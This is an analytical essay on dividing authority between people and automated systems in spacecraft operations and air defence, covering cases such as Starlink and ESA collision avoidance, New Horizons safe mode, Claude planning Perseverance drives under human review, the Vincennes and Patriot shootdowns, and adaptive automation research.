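ESA faced the coordination problem in September 2019, when it moved its Aeolus weather satellite out of the way of a Starlink satellite. *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*, in The Space Review, reports ESA's Holger Krag as saying that without traffic rules, avoidance had to rely on the operators' pragmatism. SpaceX later told SpaceNews that several problems, including a bug and a holiday weekend, had disrupted communications. The Starlink satellite was being taken out of orbit as a test, with its automatic avoidance switched off. By then, Starlink's operational satellites had made 21 avoidance manoeuvres automatically, all to avoid objects that could not manoeuvre.

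ESA has since been automating its own process more cautiously. ESA's *CREAM* (2025) describes a ground-based prototype that assesses conjunctions, designs manoeuvres for controllers to carry out and helps operators negotiate. It could refer operators to a mediator if they disagree with the proposed solution. Gugeanu (2026), in *Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems*, adds that machine-learning models trained on past warnings predict how a new one will develop. The developers plan to validate the system through "shadow" operations, which run it alongside the real controllers and show where its decisions would have differed from theirs before anyone depends on it.

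The next step is to let the satellite make part of the decision. *Advancing Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Martínez, Cabral and colleagues, 2025) outlines a small demonstration satellite that could launch in 2027 or 2028. ESA's project has already developed on-board software for commanding a manoeuvre late. A satellite in low orbit is often out of contact with its ground stations, so controllers may have to decide during the last convenient pass, while software on board can wait for newer data. Nathan Benz, Starling's project manager, says his team sometimes makes a manoeuvre that would have proved unnecessary if the team could have waited. A satellite that can decide later than a person would manoeuvre less often, which seems a better argument for on-board avoidance than reaction speed.

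### Safe mode

Because of the signal delay, controllers of a distant probe rely on *fault protection*. This software monitors quantities such as temperature, battery charge and pointing, and runs a prepared response when one goes out of limits. It usually acts only if the problem persists. The first response may be small, such as restarting an instrument or switching to a spare. If that fails or the fault is serious, the probe enters *safe mode*. It stops its scientific work, shuts down what it doesn't need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun if it has them, and waits for instructions.

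The software therefore has full authority to stop the mission, but people decide what went wrong and when to start again. This division is cautious because an unnecessary stop means losing a few days of observations, while continuing with an undiagnosed fault could mean losing the spacecraft.

NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Its main computer had overloaded while compressing stored data and recording the flyby commands at the same time. The probe switched to its backup computer and radioed Earth. A message and its reply took nine hours, but the engineers found the cause and had the probe back on schedule by 7 July.

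The same response during the flyby would have been a disaster, because New Horizons was moving too fast to stop and would never pass Pluto again. The engineers had prepared a different mode for those days, in which the probe would try to clear a fault and resume observing without waiting for Earth. They had decided beforehand that finishing the observations, even imperfectly, mattered more than protecting the spacecraft from another fault.

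The problem is more extreme for a lander, which can't stop halfway down. ESA's Schiaparelli lander was descending to Mars under its parachute in October 2016 when a sensor that measured its rotation stayed at its maximum reading for about a second longer than expected. The navigation software combined this reading with other data and calculated that the lander was below ground level. Schiaparelli was still about 3.7 kilometres up when it released its parachute, fired its braking thrusters briefly and switched on equipment meant for use after landing, and it crashed.

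No controller could have prevented the loss of the lander, so the only human decisions that could have helped were those made during design and testing. A check that rejected a negative altitude might have saved it. But a lander that rejects its sensor data must still base its descent on something, whereas Auto GCAS can leave the pilot flying.

### Four levels for a spacecraft

The European standard for spacecraft operations, ECSS-E-ST-70-11C, defines four levels of autonomy in carrying out a mission. The last column below is an interpretation of what each level leaves to the controllers.

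| Level | How the spacecraft works | What controllers decide |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Follows live commands from the ground, with a few on-board safety functions | Almost every action |
| E2 | Runs a stored schedule of timed commands | The whole plan |
| E3 | Starts stored procedures when certain events occur | The procedures and what triggers them |
| E4 | Plans and replans its own actions to meet a goal | The goals and limits |

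The standard has separate levels for the response to failures. At level F1, the spacecraft makes itself safe and leaves recovery to ground controllers. At F2, it also recovers and resumes its mission on its own. New Horizons behaved like an F1 spacecraft on 4 July, but would have behaved more like an F2 spacecraft if a failure had occurred during the flyby, so a single spacecraft can need both levels, depending on what it is doing.

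The European levels grade ordinary work and failures separately. This improves on the ten-level scale, which has no place for a system that works independently but stops when something breaks. The European levels are less specific about human approval, though. A probe at E4 might plan its own observations and carry them out at once, or it might send the plan to Earth and wait for consent. A Starlink satellite planning how to stay in its box is close to E4, but the level doesn't show whether anyone can stop the manoeuvre.

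### An AI plans a drive on Mars

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. This gave the AI little authority, because planning a drive is separate from approving it. People normally study images and terrain data, then mark waypoints for the rover to follow. Claude did this instead, using orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. The rover covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

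The AI ran on Earth, and the engineers tested its commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them, so they were in the loop for the route. Signal delay prevents people from steering a rover live, but they can still spend hours on a plan before transmitting it. Two successful drives show that the AI can produce usable routes. Because people checked those routes, the drives don't show how often an unchecked route would have led the rover into soft sand.

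Controllers leave much of the Mars rover Perseverance's driving to its software. Its navigation system photographs the ground ahead, builds a map and picks a way round rocks as the rover moves. The rover's engineers reported in 2023 that this system had evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover covered in its first Martian year. Another program can choose rocks for the rover's laser to study. Controllers don't approve each turn or rock, but they set the destination, mark areas to avoid and limit how much the rover may tilt.

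It makes sense to give the older software more freedom than the AI route planner. Its task is narrower, it measures the rocks directly, and it can stop the rover if it finds no safe path. Stopping is usually safe and does little more than delay the rover until the next message from Earth. The AI route planner makes broader judgements, which people have ample time to check. Its main benefit is saving human planners work, which would matter more if NASA had several rovers to direct.

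### Who flies the last few metres?

A crew on board can take over from the spacecraft at once. Docking is also slow enough for a trained astronaut to notice a drift and respond. At a closing speed of 0.1 metres per second, the last ten metres take 100 seconds. NASA requires that the crew be able to control a spacecraft's flight path and attitude by hand, except in parts of the launch where doing so would not help.

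SpaceX's Crew Dragon normally docks with the International Space Station by itself, while its crew and the station's crew watch. On its first crewed flight, in May 2020, Doug Hurley tested the touchscreen controls soon after launch and again about 220 metres from the station. He then returned control to the software, which completed the docking. The astronauts are on the loop, meaning they keep the authority to call off the approach and, if necessary, to fly it themselves.

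Boeing's Starliner also docks automatically, but on its first crewed flight, in June 2024, five of the 28 small thrusters on its service module failed during the approach. Butch Wilmore, the commander, flew by hand as they failed, and later said the spacecraft reached a point where it could no longer control its motion in every direction. After telling the crew to take their hands off the controls, flight controllers in Houston reset the thrusters. Enough recovered for the software to finish the docking. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, though nobody was hurt.

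Manual control is therefore a backup for software and sensors but not for thrusters, because the pilot and the computer use the same ones. Wilmore could hold the spacecraft near the station while the controllers, who had data and reset commands that he lacked, worked on the problem. Saving the approach required the pilot, the ground team and the software in turn, so it is not evidence that manual flying alone was enough or that the crew were unnecessary.

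NASA later decided to bring Starliner home empty, and the spacecraft undocked and landed automatically that September. Engineers first had to load new settings, because nobody would be aboard to step in if something failed near the station.

Manual control is a poor backup if the pilot has less information than the software would have had. In June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, aboard the Russian space station Mir, was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards the station by remote control to test a manual docking system. The automatic docking system's radar was switched off for the test, and he had to judge the ship's speed and distance mostly from a television picture. The ship came in too fast, struck the station and punctured one of its modules, which the crew had to seal off.

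NASA tested manual flying in more favourable conditions on Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in 2026. After their Orion capsule separated from the rocket's upper stage on the first day, Victor Glover used hand controllers to fly it towards the spent stage and around it. He could look out of the windows as well as at the displays. The stage had no docking equipment, so the crew did not dock. The test showed NASA how Orion handled near another object before later crews have to dock with a lunar lander. The flight plan also called for the astronauts to steer Orion in deep space with two different thruster settings.

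As Bainbridge's argument implies, crews who usually let the software dock for them will need more practice than a few sessions like these. An astronaut who is out of practice can still call off the approach and back away. This takes much less skill than completing the approach, and if the spacecraft is moving slowly, there is usually time to try again.

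## What goes wrong when threat response is automatic?

In automatic threat response, a system classifies something as an attack and then starts manoeuvres, jamming, decoys or weapons by itself. Unlike an astronaut approaching a docking port, a missile crew that has fired at the wrong aircraft can't back away and try again. Official inquiries into two mistaken shootings show how the classification can go wrong, although people gave the order to fire in both cases.

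### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its task in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

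The radar picked up the Tornado as it began its descent. The battery sent a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) radio challenge and got no reply. The software compared the flight profile and the missing reply with its stored criteria, then displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

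The Patriot crew believed the symbol. They had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air. The crew's decision to fire complied with their rules of engagement.

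The software already counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile, so the IFF challenge was not an independent check. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. That fault misled both the software and the people checking it. The coalition's aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the missile battery had not loaded it.

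The battery's crew could have prevented the shot by waiting, because the Tornado's path was about to change and the software would then probably have reclassified it. Their headquarters had a wider view of the airspace and might have recognised the Tornado as friendly. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Tornado's crew had a procedure for flying with a failed IFF but didn't know that theirs had failed.

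In April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly (The Register, 2004). According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the system had classed one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The F/A-18 must have been the supposed ballistic missile. That mistake is more surprising, because ballistic missiles follow an arc that no aircraft normally flies. The board's full report is secret, and its public summary doesn't explain what this Patriot crew believed or who could have stopped them.

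The board criticised how Patriot worked in general. It described the operating protocol as "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and weak links between air-defence systems could leave a battery "very much alone".

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced air-defence system, which combined radar, computers and missiles. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The flight left 27 minutes late and lasted seven minutes.

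The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes the differences investigators found between the ship's recovered data tapes and the crew's testimony.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| IFF code | One code throughout, of a type that airliners use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
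| Height | A steady climb, to about 13,000 feet at missile launch | A descent in the last half-minute or so, to about 7,800 feet in several memories |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots, in the ship's later report |
| Position | Inside the airway, three to four miles from its centre | Not on the centre line, where airliners usually flew |

Aegis tracked the airliner correctly but couldn't identify aircraft types. The crew first labelled the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" and then "F-14". The second label came from a separate IFF display. An operator had selected the airliner at take-off and left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so the display kept receiving signals from the area around the airport after the airliner had left. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague added that label to the large screen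 in front of the captain.

The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. The inquiry's medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort evidence to fit the story they expect. The inquiry also thought an operator might have confused range with height. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, blames a change of track number. The computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about the old number, the answer he got described the jet instead of the airliner.

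The inquiry had ruled out a related fault, in which two aircraft share one number on the data link. But its timeline shows that an operator briefly called up the old number and found an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The crew reported a similar speed for the airliner, so Cox's explanation probably accounts for at least part of the error.

Several people could have stopped the shot:

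- Captain Will Rogers, who turned the firing key, had known of the contact for about three minutes and 40 seconds. He spent most of that time on the gunboats.
- His air-defence adviser had the correct height on a small display directly in front of him, but passed on the shouted reports of a descent without looking at it.
- Another officer saw the aircraft climbing, jumped up and suggested it might be an airliner. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.
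- The admiral commanding US forces in the Gulf agreed to the shot by radio, provided the ship gave a warning first. He had no live data with which to check what Vincennes told him.
- The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat. Cox writes that he assumed Vincennes had a better picture than he did, and so kept his view to himself.

The machine could not fire until Rogers consented, and his superior consented too. The two approvals gave the passengers almost no protection because both men relied on the same few reports. A second approval adds little if the second person has no separate evidence.

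Some of the other evidence against the airliner was also weak. It was flying towards Vincennes, but the ship was only a mile from the centre of the airway, so any airliner on that route would have done the same. It didn't answer the ship's warnings, but more than half of these went out on a military frequency, and the inquiry thought the pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the civil one. The captain of Sides had aimed his fire-control radar at the aircraft to see whether it would react, as a fighter with a warning receiver probably would. Heaccepted its lack of reaction as evidence that it was an airliner, while the crew of Vincennes treated its failure to answer as evidence of an attack.

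American commanders disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that even with the correct height and IFF code, Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft closing on his ship during a battle. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view is more convincing, because the inquiry considered height one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

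Crowe also told reporters that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to show that the aircraft wasn't joining the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. By then, the ship would fire unless the aircraft was shown to be harmless. Rogers formally had to consent to the shot, but a consent procedure with that default works much like an automatic system that fires when time runs out unless the commander vetoes it.

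The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computers alone. This is a good reason to show people the machine's data clearly, and the inquiry recommended an option to display altitude on the large screens. But it does little to support automatic firing, because a program set to shoot at any "assumed enemy" that kept approaching and ignored warnings would also have destroyed the airliner.

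### A drone that nobody assessed

At Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, the watch crew made the opposite mistake. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit the living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The Washington Post (2025) obtained part of the Army's investigation, which found the attack was most likely preventable.

About 90 minutes before the explosion, the base was warned that local militias were discussing an attack. At 5:30 a.m., the watch crew and their main camera were following a US drone coming in to land. A minute later, an unknown object appeared on their screen, approaching from the south. Nobody assessed it as a threat or told the sleeping soldiers to take cover, and it exploded four minutes later.

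The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say* reported soon afterwards that personnel at the base had mistaken the attacking drone for the returning one. The later investigation found instead that nobody had really judged whether it was friendly. Members of the crew remembered two objects they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter. The radars didn't classify objects as drones, the crew were exhausted, and the enlisted leader's team "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions".

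*Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026), an article written from inside the defence industry, includes Tower 22 among failures of the decisions that follow detection, and notes that no interceptor was fired. But automatic permission to fire would have changed nothing, because the base had no interceptors. Its only defences against drones were electronic, and Army commanders had refused its request for a system that could shoot them down.

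Four minutes is long enough for many people to reach a bunker, so an automatic alarm might have saved lives. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe how Israel's Home Front Command lets a radar detection trigger a public warning within seconds, under rules people wrote and rehearsed beforehand. A false warning does much less harm than shooting down the returning drone, let alone an airliner.

### Why an alarm means less in peacetime

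An alarm's reliability depends on how many of the contacts are hostile as well as on how good the classifier is. The chance that an alarm is right is:

*hostile share × detection rate ÷ (hostile share × detection rate + harmless share × false-alarm rate)*

Suppose a classifier detects 99% of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one contact in 1,000 is hostile, then 100,000 contacts include 100 hostile ones, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. So only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. That percentage rises as hostile contacts become more common.

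| Hostile share | Correct alarms per 100,000 contacts | False alarms per 100,000 contacts | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |

In a mass attack, where half the contacts are hostile, firing on every alarm makes sense because the alarm is nearly always right and each delay may let a missile through. If the crew keep the same rule after the attack ends, about ten in every 11 alarms will be false, because few contacts are now hostile. The software works as well as it did during the attack, and the symbol on the screen looks the same.

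Patriot's record in Iraq shows the same effect. The Defense Science Board counted nine enemy ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but those two were a large share of Patriot engagements because there were so few real targets. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly aircraft at 18% of engagements, which matches two out of 11, and called the rate unacceptable.

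A better classifier would help, but if one contact in 1,000 is hostile, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%, or one harmless contact in 100,000, for 99% of its alarms to be right. Adding a second check is more practical. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, then when both raise an alarm, they are right about 91% of the time. The Tornado's IFF challenge added almost nothing because it was not independent.

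The arithmetic leaves out the uncertainty about what share of contacts is hostile. At least 1,775 airline flights passed through the region's main control centre in a week around the time of the Vincennes disaster, while the Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on shipping had come five months earlier. A contact picked at random was almost certainly harmless. But Rogers had good reasons to think the contact he faced was more dangerous than average, because his ship was already in a fight, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

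The chance that a contact is hostile can rise a great deal and still be small. If one contact in 10,000 is hostile on an ordinary day, and the circumstances make a hostile contact 500 times as likely, the chance is still only 5%. A crew can't work this out in four minutes, but someone could do it for them before the patrol.

The false-alarm rate can also rise. A mass attack brings jamming, debris and damaged transponders, any of which could make harmless aircraft look hostile. The 99% figure is therefore optimistic for a real battle, even if half the contacts are enemies.

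### Actions that a crew can take back

An alarm that is right 9% of the time is reliable enough for releasing decoys but far too unreliable for opening fire. A pilot who responds to every such alarm would waste about ten decoy releases for each one needed, or attack about ten harmless aircraft for each hostile one, so it would make little sense to give both responses the same trigger.

| Response | Can the crew undo it? | Harm if the contact is harmless |
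|---|---|---|
| Sounding an alarm | Yes | Lost time, and less trust in the next alarm |
| Turning away | Usually, if there is room | A lost position, or a collision in close formation |
| Jamming | They can stop it | Disruption to friendly radios and radars |
| Aiming a fire-control radar | They can stop it | None for an airliner, but a fighter may treat it as an attack |
| Releasing decoys | No, but the effect is brief | Fewer decoys for a real attack |
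| Firing a missile | Rarely, once it has left the launcher | Deaths, and perhaps retaliation |

A designer should consider both whether a crew can undo an automatic response and how much damage it can do first. Releasing decoys is irreversible but may do little harm, whereas a jet that turns into its wingman can do harm before anyone reverses the turn.

A less drastic response is sometimes available, but it carries its own risk. The Patriot crew could have switched off their radar, which gives an anti-radiation missile no signal to follow, although some of these missiles store the location of the signal's source. But without radar, the battery could not have detected the ballistic missiles it was there to stop. The crew would have needed permission beforehand to accept that gap, and a neighbouring battery to cover it.

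### Provoking a response

An opponent who learns what triggers an automatic defence can set it off on purpose. If a jet carries 60 flares and releases six whenever it detects what looks like a missile, ten convincing fakes will use them up. Interceptors can run out in the same way, and they cost far more. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that warships in the Red Sea defeated hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors costing a hundred times as much as their targets. They also ask what would happen if an adversary learned what makes Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, switch to more automation.

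The opponent may instead fake an attack to gather information. A radar that switches on in response reveals its position, and a jammer reveals the frequencies it can cover. In the worst case, someone could trick the defender into shooting at a neutral aircraft and taking the blame.

Deception can also produce the opposite error. Iranian and Iraqi military aircraft had both sometimes followed airline routes over the Gulf, so the crew of the Vincennes couldn't assume that an aircraft in an airway was civilian. At Tower 22, the attackers may have timed their drone to arrive while one of the base's own drones was returning. If a rule spared everything in an airway or near a returning friendly drone, an enemy could avoid being fired on by flying there.

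Adjusting the system's sensitivity can't solve both problems, because it makes one kind of deception harder and the other easier. Limiting how much of its supplies the system may use without a person's approval works better. A jet might release two sets of decoys automatically and keep the rest until the pilot has assessed the situation. The limit would have to be higher in a real mass attack, when the pilot has less time to do so.

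### One mistake, several responses

The danger grows when several subsystems act on the same classification. Sharing it makes the jet's response coherent, but a single error then makes every part of the response wrong. Suppose a jet has four defensive subsystems, and each wrongly detects an attack in 1% of harmless encounters. If each uses its own evidence and their errors are independent, all four will react to the same harmless contact about once in 100 million encounters, compared with once in 100 if they all take their classification from one shared program.

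The jet then turns, releases flares, starts its jammer and shows the pilot an available shot. The pilot could easily take these responses as confirmation from four separate systems, although three of them are only acting on information from the fourth.

The crew of Vincennes did much the same. One misread code produced the F-14 label on the large screen. They then radioed warnings to an "Iranian F-14", reported an F-14 to the admiral and passed the identification to Sides. Each repetition made the claim sound better established, though no new evidence had come in.

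The responses can also block the evidence that would expose the mistake. A hard turn may take the contact out of the jet camera's view, and jamming may drown out a friendly pilot's radio call. The pilot needs to see the sensor reading behind each response. A safer design would also require evidence for the return shot from a source that wasn't used to trigger the decoys.

### When two defences react to each other

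During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News. The Defense Science Board says the attackers believed they were striking an enemy battery. The U.S. Army identifies the aircraft as an Air Force F-16 and reports no deaths or injuries.

A person was flying the F-16, so someone could at least have hesitated. If both sides were automatic, the exchange might run like this:

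1. A ship's radar locks on to an unidentified aircraft to get a better measurement.
2. The aircraft's software classes the lock as the start of an attack and begins jamming.
3. The ship's software classes the jamming as hostile and fires.
4. The aircraft's software detects the missile and fires back at the ship.

If each step in an exchange between two automatic systems takes a second, both sides have fired within four seconds. A trained pilot needs about that long just to respond to a clear warning. Neither commander chose to start a fight, and both systems followed their rules correctly.

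Testing either system alone wouldn't reveal the problem, as with two satellites that both manoeuvre automatically. NASA and SpaceX could share their plans, but rival armed forces are unlikely to show each other the rules that trigger their weapons. Each side can still interrupt the sequence by itself. It could automate only responses that don't look like an attack, such as turning away or releasing decoys, and require a person's consent for jamming, radar locks and weapons. Delaying the jammer would cost the jet some protection, and whether that is acceptable depends on how likely a real attack is.

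### The case against waiting

Defenders of fast responses point out that hesitating can also get people killed. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate USS Stark by mistake, and 37 sailors died. The Navy then told its commanders in the Gulf that they didn't have to be shot at before they responded. According to the chairman's endorsement in the U.S. Department of Defense report, Rogers had to assume that an Iranian fighter might be carrying missiles, and needed to act before it came much closer than ten miles. The aircraft was covering five or six miles a minute, so if he had waited to be certain, it could have fired first.

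The case for Patriot is also strong. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. Coalition commanders feared that such missiles might carry chemical warheads. A slower system might have saved the three aircrew who died in the two mistaken shootings, but it might also have let through a missile that could have killed many more people in a crowded camp.

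This supports quick firing at ballistic missiles, which move fast and have no innocent explanation in a war zone. It gives much less support to the broad criteria that led to a descending Tornado being classified as an anti-radiation missile. However, the two cases can't be separated completely, because the software seems to have misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but still recommended more operator involvement and control.

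Waiting also helps only if it produces better evidence. A few more seconds would probably have saved the Tornado, because its path was about to change and the software was still tracking it. Rogers had said he would fire at 20 miles and held off until about ten, but his crew's reports became less accurate during that time. Checking the altitude display once would have helped him more than another minute of shouted reports.

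How long a crew should wait before firing depends on the share of contacts that are hostile. If it is one in 1,000, waiting for a second, independent sign of attack will spare many harmless aircraft and only rarely let an attacker through. In a mass attack, the same wait would spare very few harmless aircraft and might get the crew killed. The share can change this much within an hour, faster than anyone is likely to rewrite the rules.

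## Should authority be fixed in advance or change with the threat?

A rule that suits a quiet patrol may get people killed in a mass attack, which seems a good reason to vary the machine's authority with the danger. However, the crew then have to keep track of who is in charge of what, and they can make mistakes. Four proposals address this problem, and they differ mainly over who may change the division of work once a mission has begun.

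### A fixed division

The simplest proposal is to divide the work permanently by function. People set the goals and control the weapons, and software does the flying. Major Search wants operators to tolerate surprising manoeuvres but takes roughly this position, refusing to let an agent select targets or fire. Supporters value a fixed division because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the situation. Pilots train for one set of duties, investigators know afterwards who made the decision, and an enemy can't trick the system into reducing human control.

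The drawback is that a force can then shoot only as fast as its people can approve shots, however urgent the fight. Flying and fighting are also hard to separate fully. Software that controls where a drone flies largely determines which targets come within reach, so it may narrow the pilot's choice well before the pilot decides whether to approve a shot.

### Letting the pilot choose

Supporters of delegation accept that the best division of authority varies, but want the person responsible for the outcome to set it. Around 2000, British defence researchers developed one scheme, Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), for the Cognitive Cockpit, a project on decision aids for fighter pilots. PACT has six levels.

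| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | Nothing | Performs the task |
| At call | Advises if asked | Asks, decides and acts |
| Advisory | Offers advice unasked | Accepts or ignores it |
| In support | Advises, and acts if authorised | Gives or withholds consent |
| Direct support | Acts on its own advice unless stopped | Can veto the action |
| Automatic | Acts by itself | Can interrupt |

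Under PACT, the pilot agrees a level for each task, as a kind of contract with the computer. A pilot might set the decoys to "automatic", the jammer to "direct support" and the return shot to "in support". The levels can come from standing defaults or from planning before the flight, and the pilot can change them in the air. The computer can also change them, but only under rules the pilot has already accepted. For example, if the pilot misses two messages, the evasive turn might switch from needing the pilot's consent to going ahead unless the pilot vetoes it.

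Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a different way to delegate, called a playbook. In American football, a coach can direct a complicated movement with a few words because the team has practised it. In the software version, a "play" is a template that breaks a task into smaller tasks, with several ways of doing each. A pilot could call "search this valley" and leave the rest to the drones, or add that they must approach from the north and keep their radars off. The software fills in whatever the pilot leaves open and reports back if it can't meet the instructions.

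Miller and Parasuraman saw this as a trade-off between workload and predictability. A pilot who only calls the play saves effort but won't know which side the drones will approach from. In a 2005 study, Parasuraman, Miller and others had people direct up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They generally did better when they could combine automated plays with direct control than when they had only one. The game is very different from combat, but the result supports the idea that people can use such flexibility well.

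Choosing a level takes work, though, and pilots often need to change it when they are busiest. A pilot dodging a missile is unlikely to reset the levels for four tasks. Good defaults help, but the more a pilot relies on them, the closer delegation comes to fixing authority in advance.

### Letting the system shift the work

In adaptive automation, the system, rather than the person, controls when it takes over tasks or hands them back. The trigger may be an event such as a missile warning, a drop in the person's performance, or a sign of overload such as a change in heart rate. Supporters argue that this gives people help when they are too busy to ask for it and returns work to them in quiet periods, which keeps them alert and in practice.

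An experiment published in 1996 by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy supports the second claim. In three half-hour sessions of a flight simulation, participants steered and managed fuel while automation handled the engine gauges, and they had to catch the automation's failures. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been missing too many failures took over, and the control groups never did. All the groups caught few failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. After the ten manual minutes, the first two groups caught significantly more.

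That shift gave work back to people, whereas Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell tested helping people under pressure in a 2007 study. Operators supervised simulated uncrewed aircraft while a neural network estimated their mental workload from signals such as brain activity. When the workload rose, the system made the task easier. Operators performed better with this help than without it, and better than when the same help came at random times. The help worked best when the workload threshold was set for each individual. These results are encouraging for adaptive automation, but they also mean that a badly tuned trigger would lose much of the benefit.

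In a more recent simulator trial that is closer to air combat, *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) had participants fly a Rafale fighter on a mission to strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles. Participants flew the mission without help, with an autopilot they could switch on, and with an AI that offered to take over control of height and heading. They could accept or reject each offer.

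| Condition | Mean performance | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64% | 33% | 14.4 |
| Autopilot the participant switches on | 81% | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| AI that offers to take over | 89% | 8.3% | 12.6 |

Most of the improvement came with the ordinary autopilot. The trial also seems to have been very small. If each flight had three targets, the percentages fit eight, three and two misses out of 24, so the AI would have beaten the autopilot by a single strike. Participants flew the same mission six times, and if they flew the conditions in the order Paul and colleagues list them, practice would have favoured the AI. The pilot had to consent to each takeover, so the trial didn't test a system that shifts tasks by itself, though Paul and colleagues envisage one that could bypass the pilot when time is short.

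### The cost of a surprise handover

In the early 1990s, James Ballas, Constance Heitmeyer and Manuel Pérez at the US Naval Research Laboratory measured how people perform when a computer hands a task back to them. Participants tracked a moving target while a second task, assessing contacts on a tactical display, alternated between them and the computer. When the second task came back to them, they were slower with the first few contacts. A display that let them act directly on the contacts made the transition smoother, but direct control could also disturb the tracking.

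The harm is much greater when people don't realise that the task is theirs again. On 6 July 2013, the pilots of Asiana flight 214 were approaching San Francisco in a Boeing 777 whose automatic throttle normally held the speed. One of them selected a mode that made the aircraft start to climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back. This left the automatic throttle switched on but no longer controlling the speed. US investigators found that the crew believed it still was. The aircraft slowed, struck the sea wall short of the runway and broke up, and three of the 307 people on board died.

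Designers can make such changes easier to notice. In the 1990s, engineers on the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an adaptive system for attack helicopters, gave the crew a small panel of four displays. The displays showed the software's estimate of the current mission and the most urgent tasks, and the crew could correct the estimate by pressing a button. Using such a panel takes a few seconds, so it is far more useful on a long mission than during a missile attack.

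### Leaving the fight to the machine

The fourth proposal abandons handing tasks back and forth during the fastest fights. Lisa Porter, formerly the Pentagon's second most senior research official, argues that defending the United States against massed missile attacks requires command systems that decide without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US–Canadian air-defence command, also wants to replace isolated systems that depend on decisions made at human speed. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* describes his goal as an automated network that responds in milliseconds.

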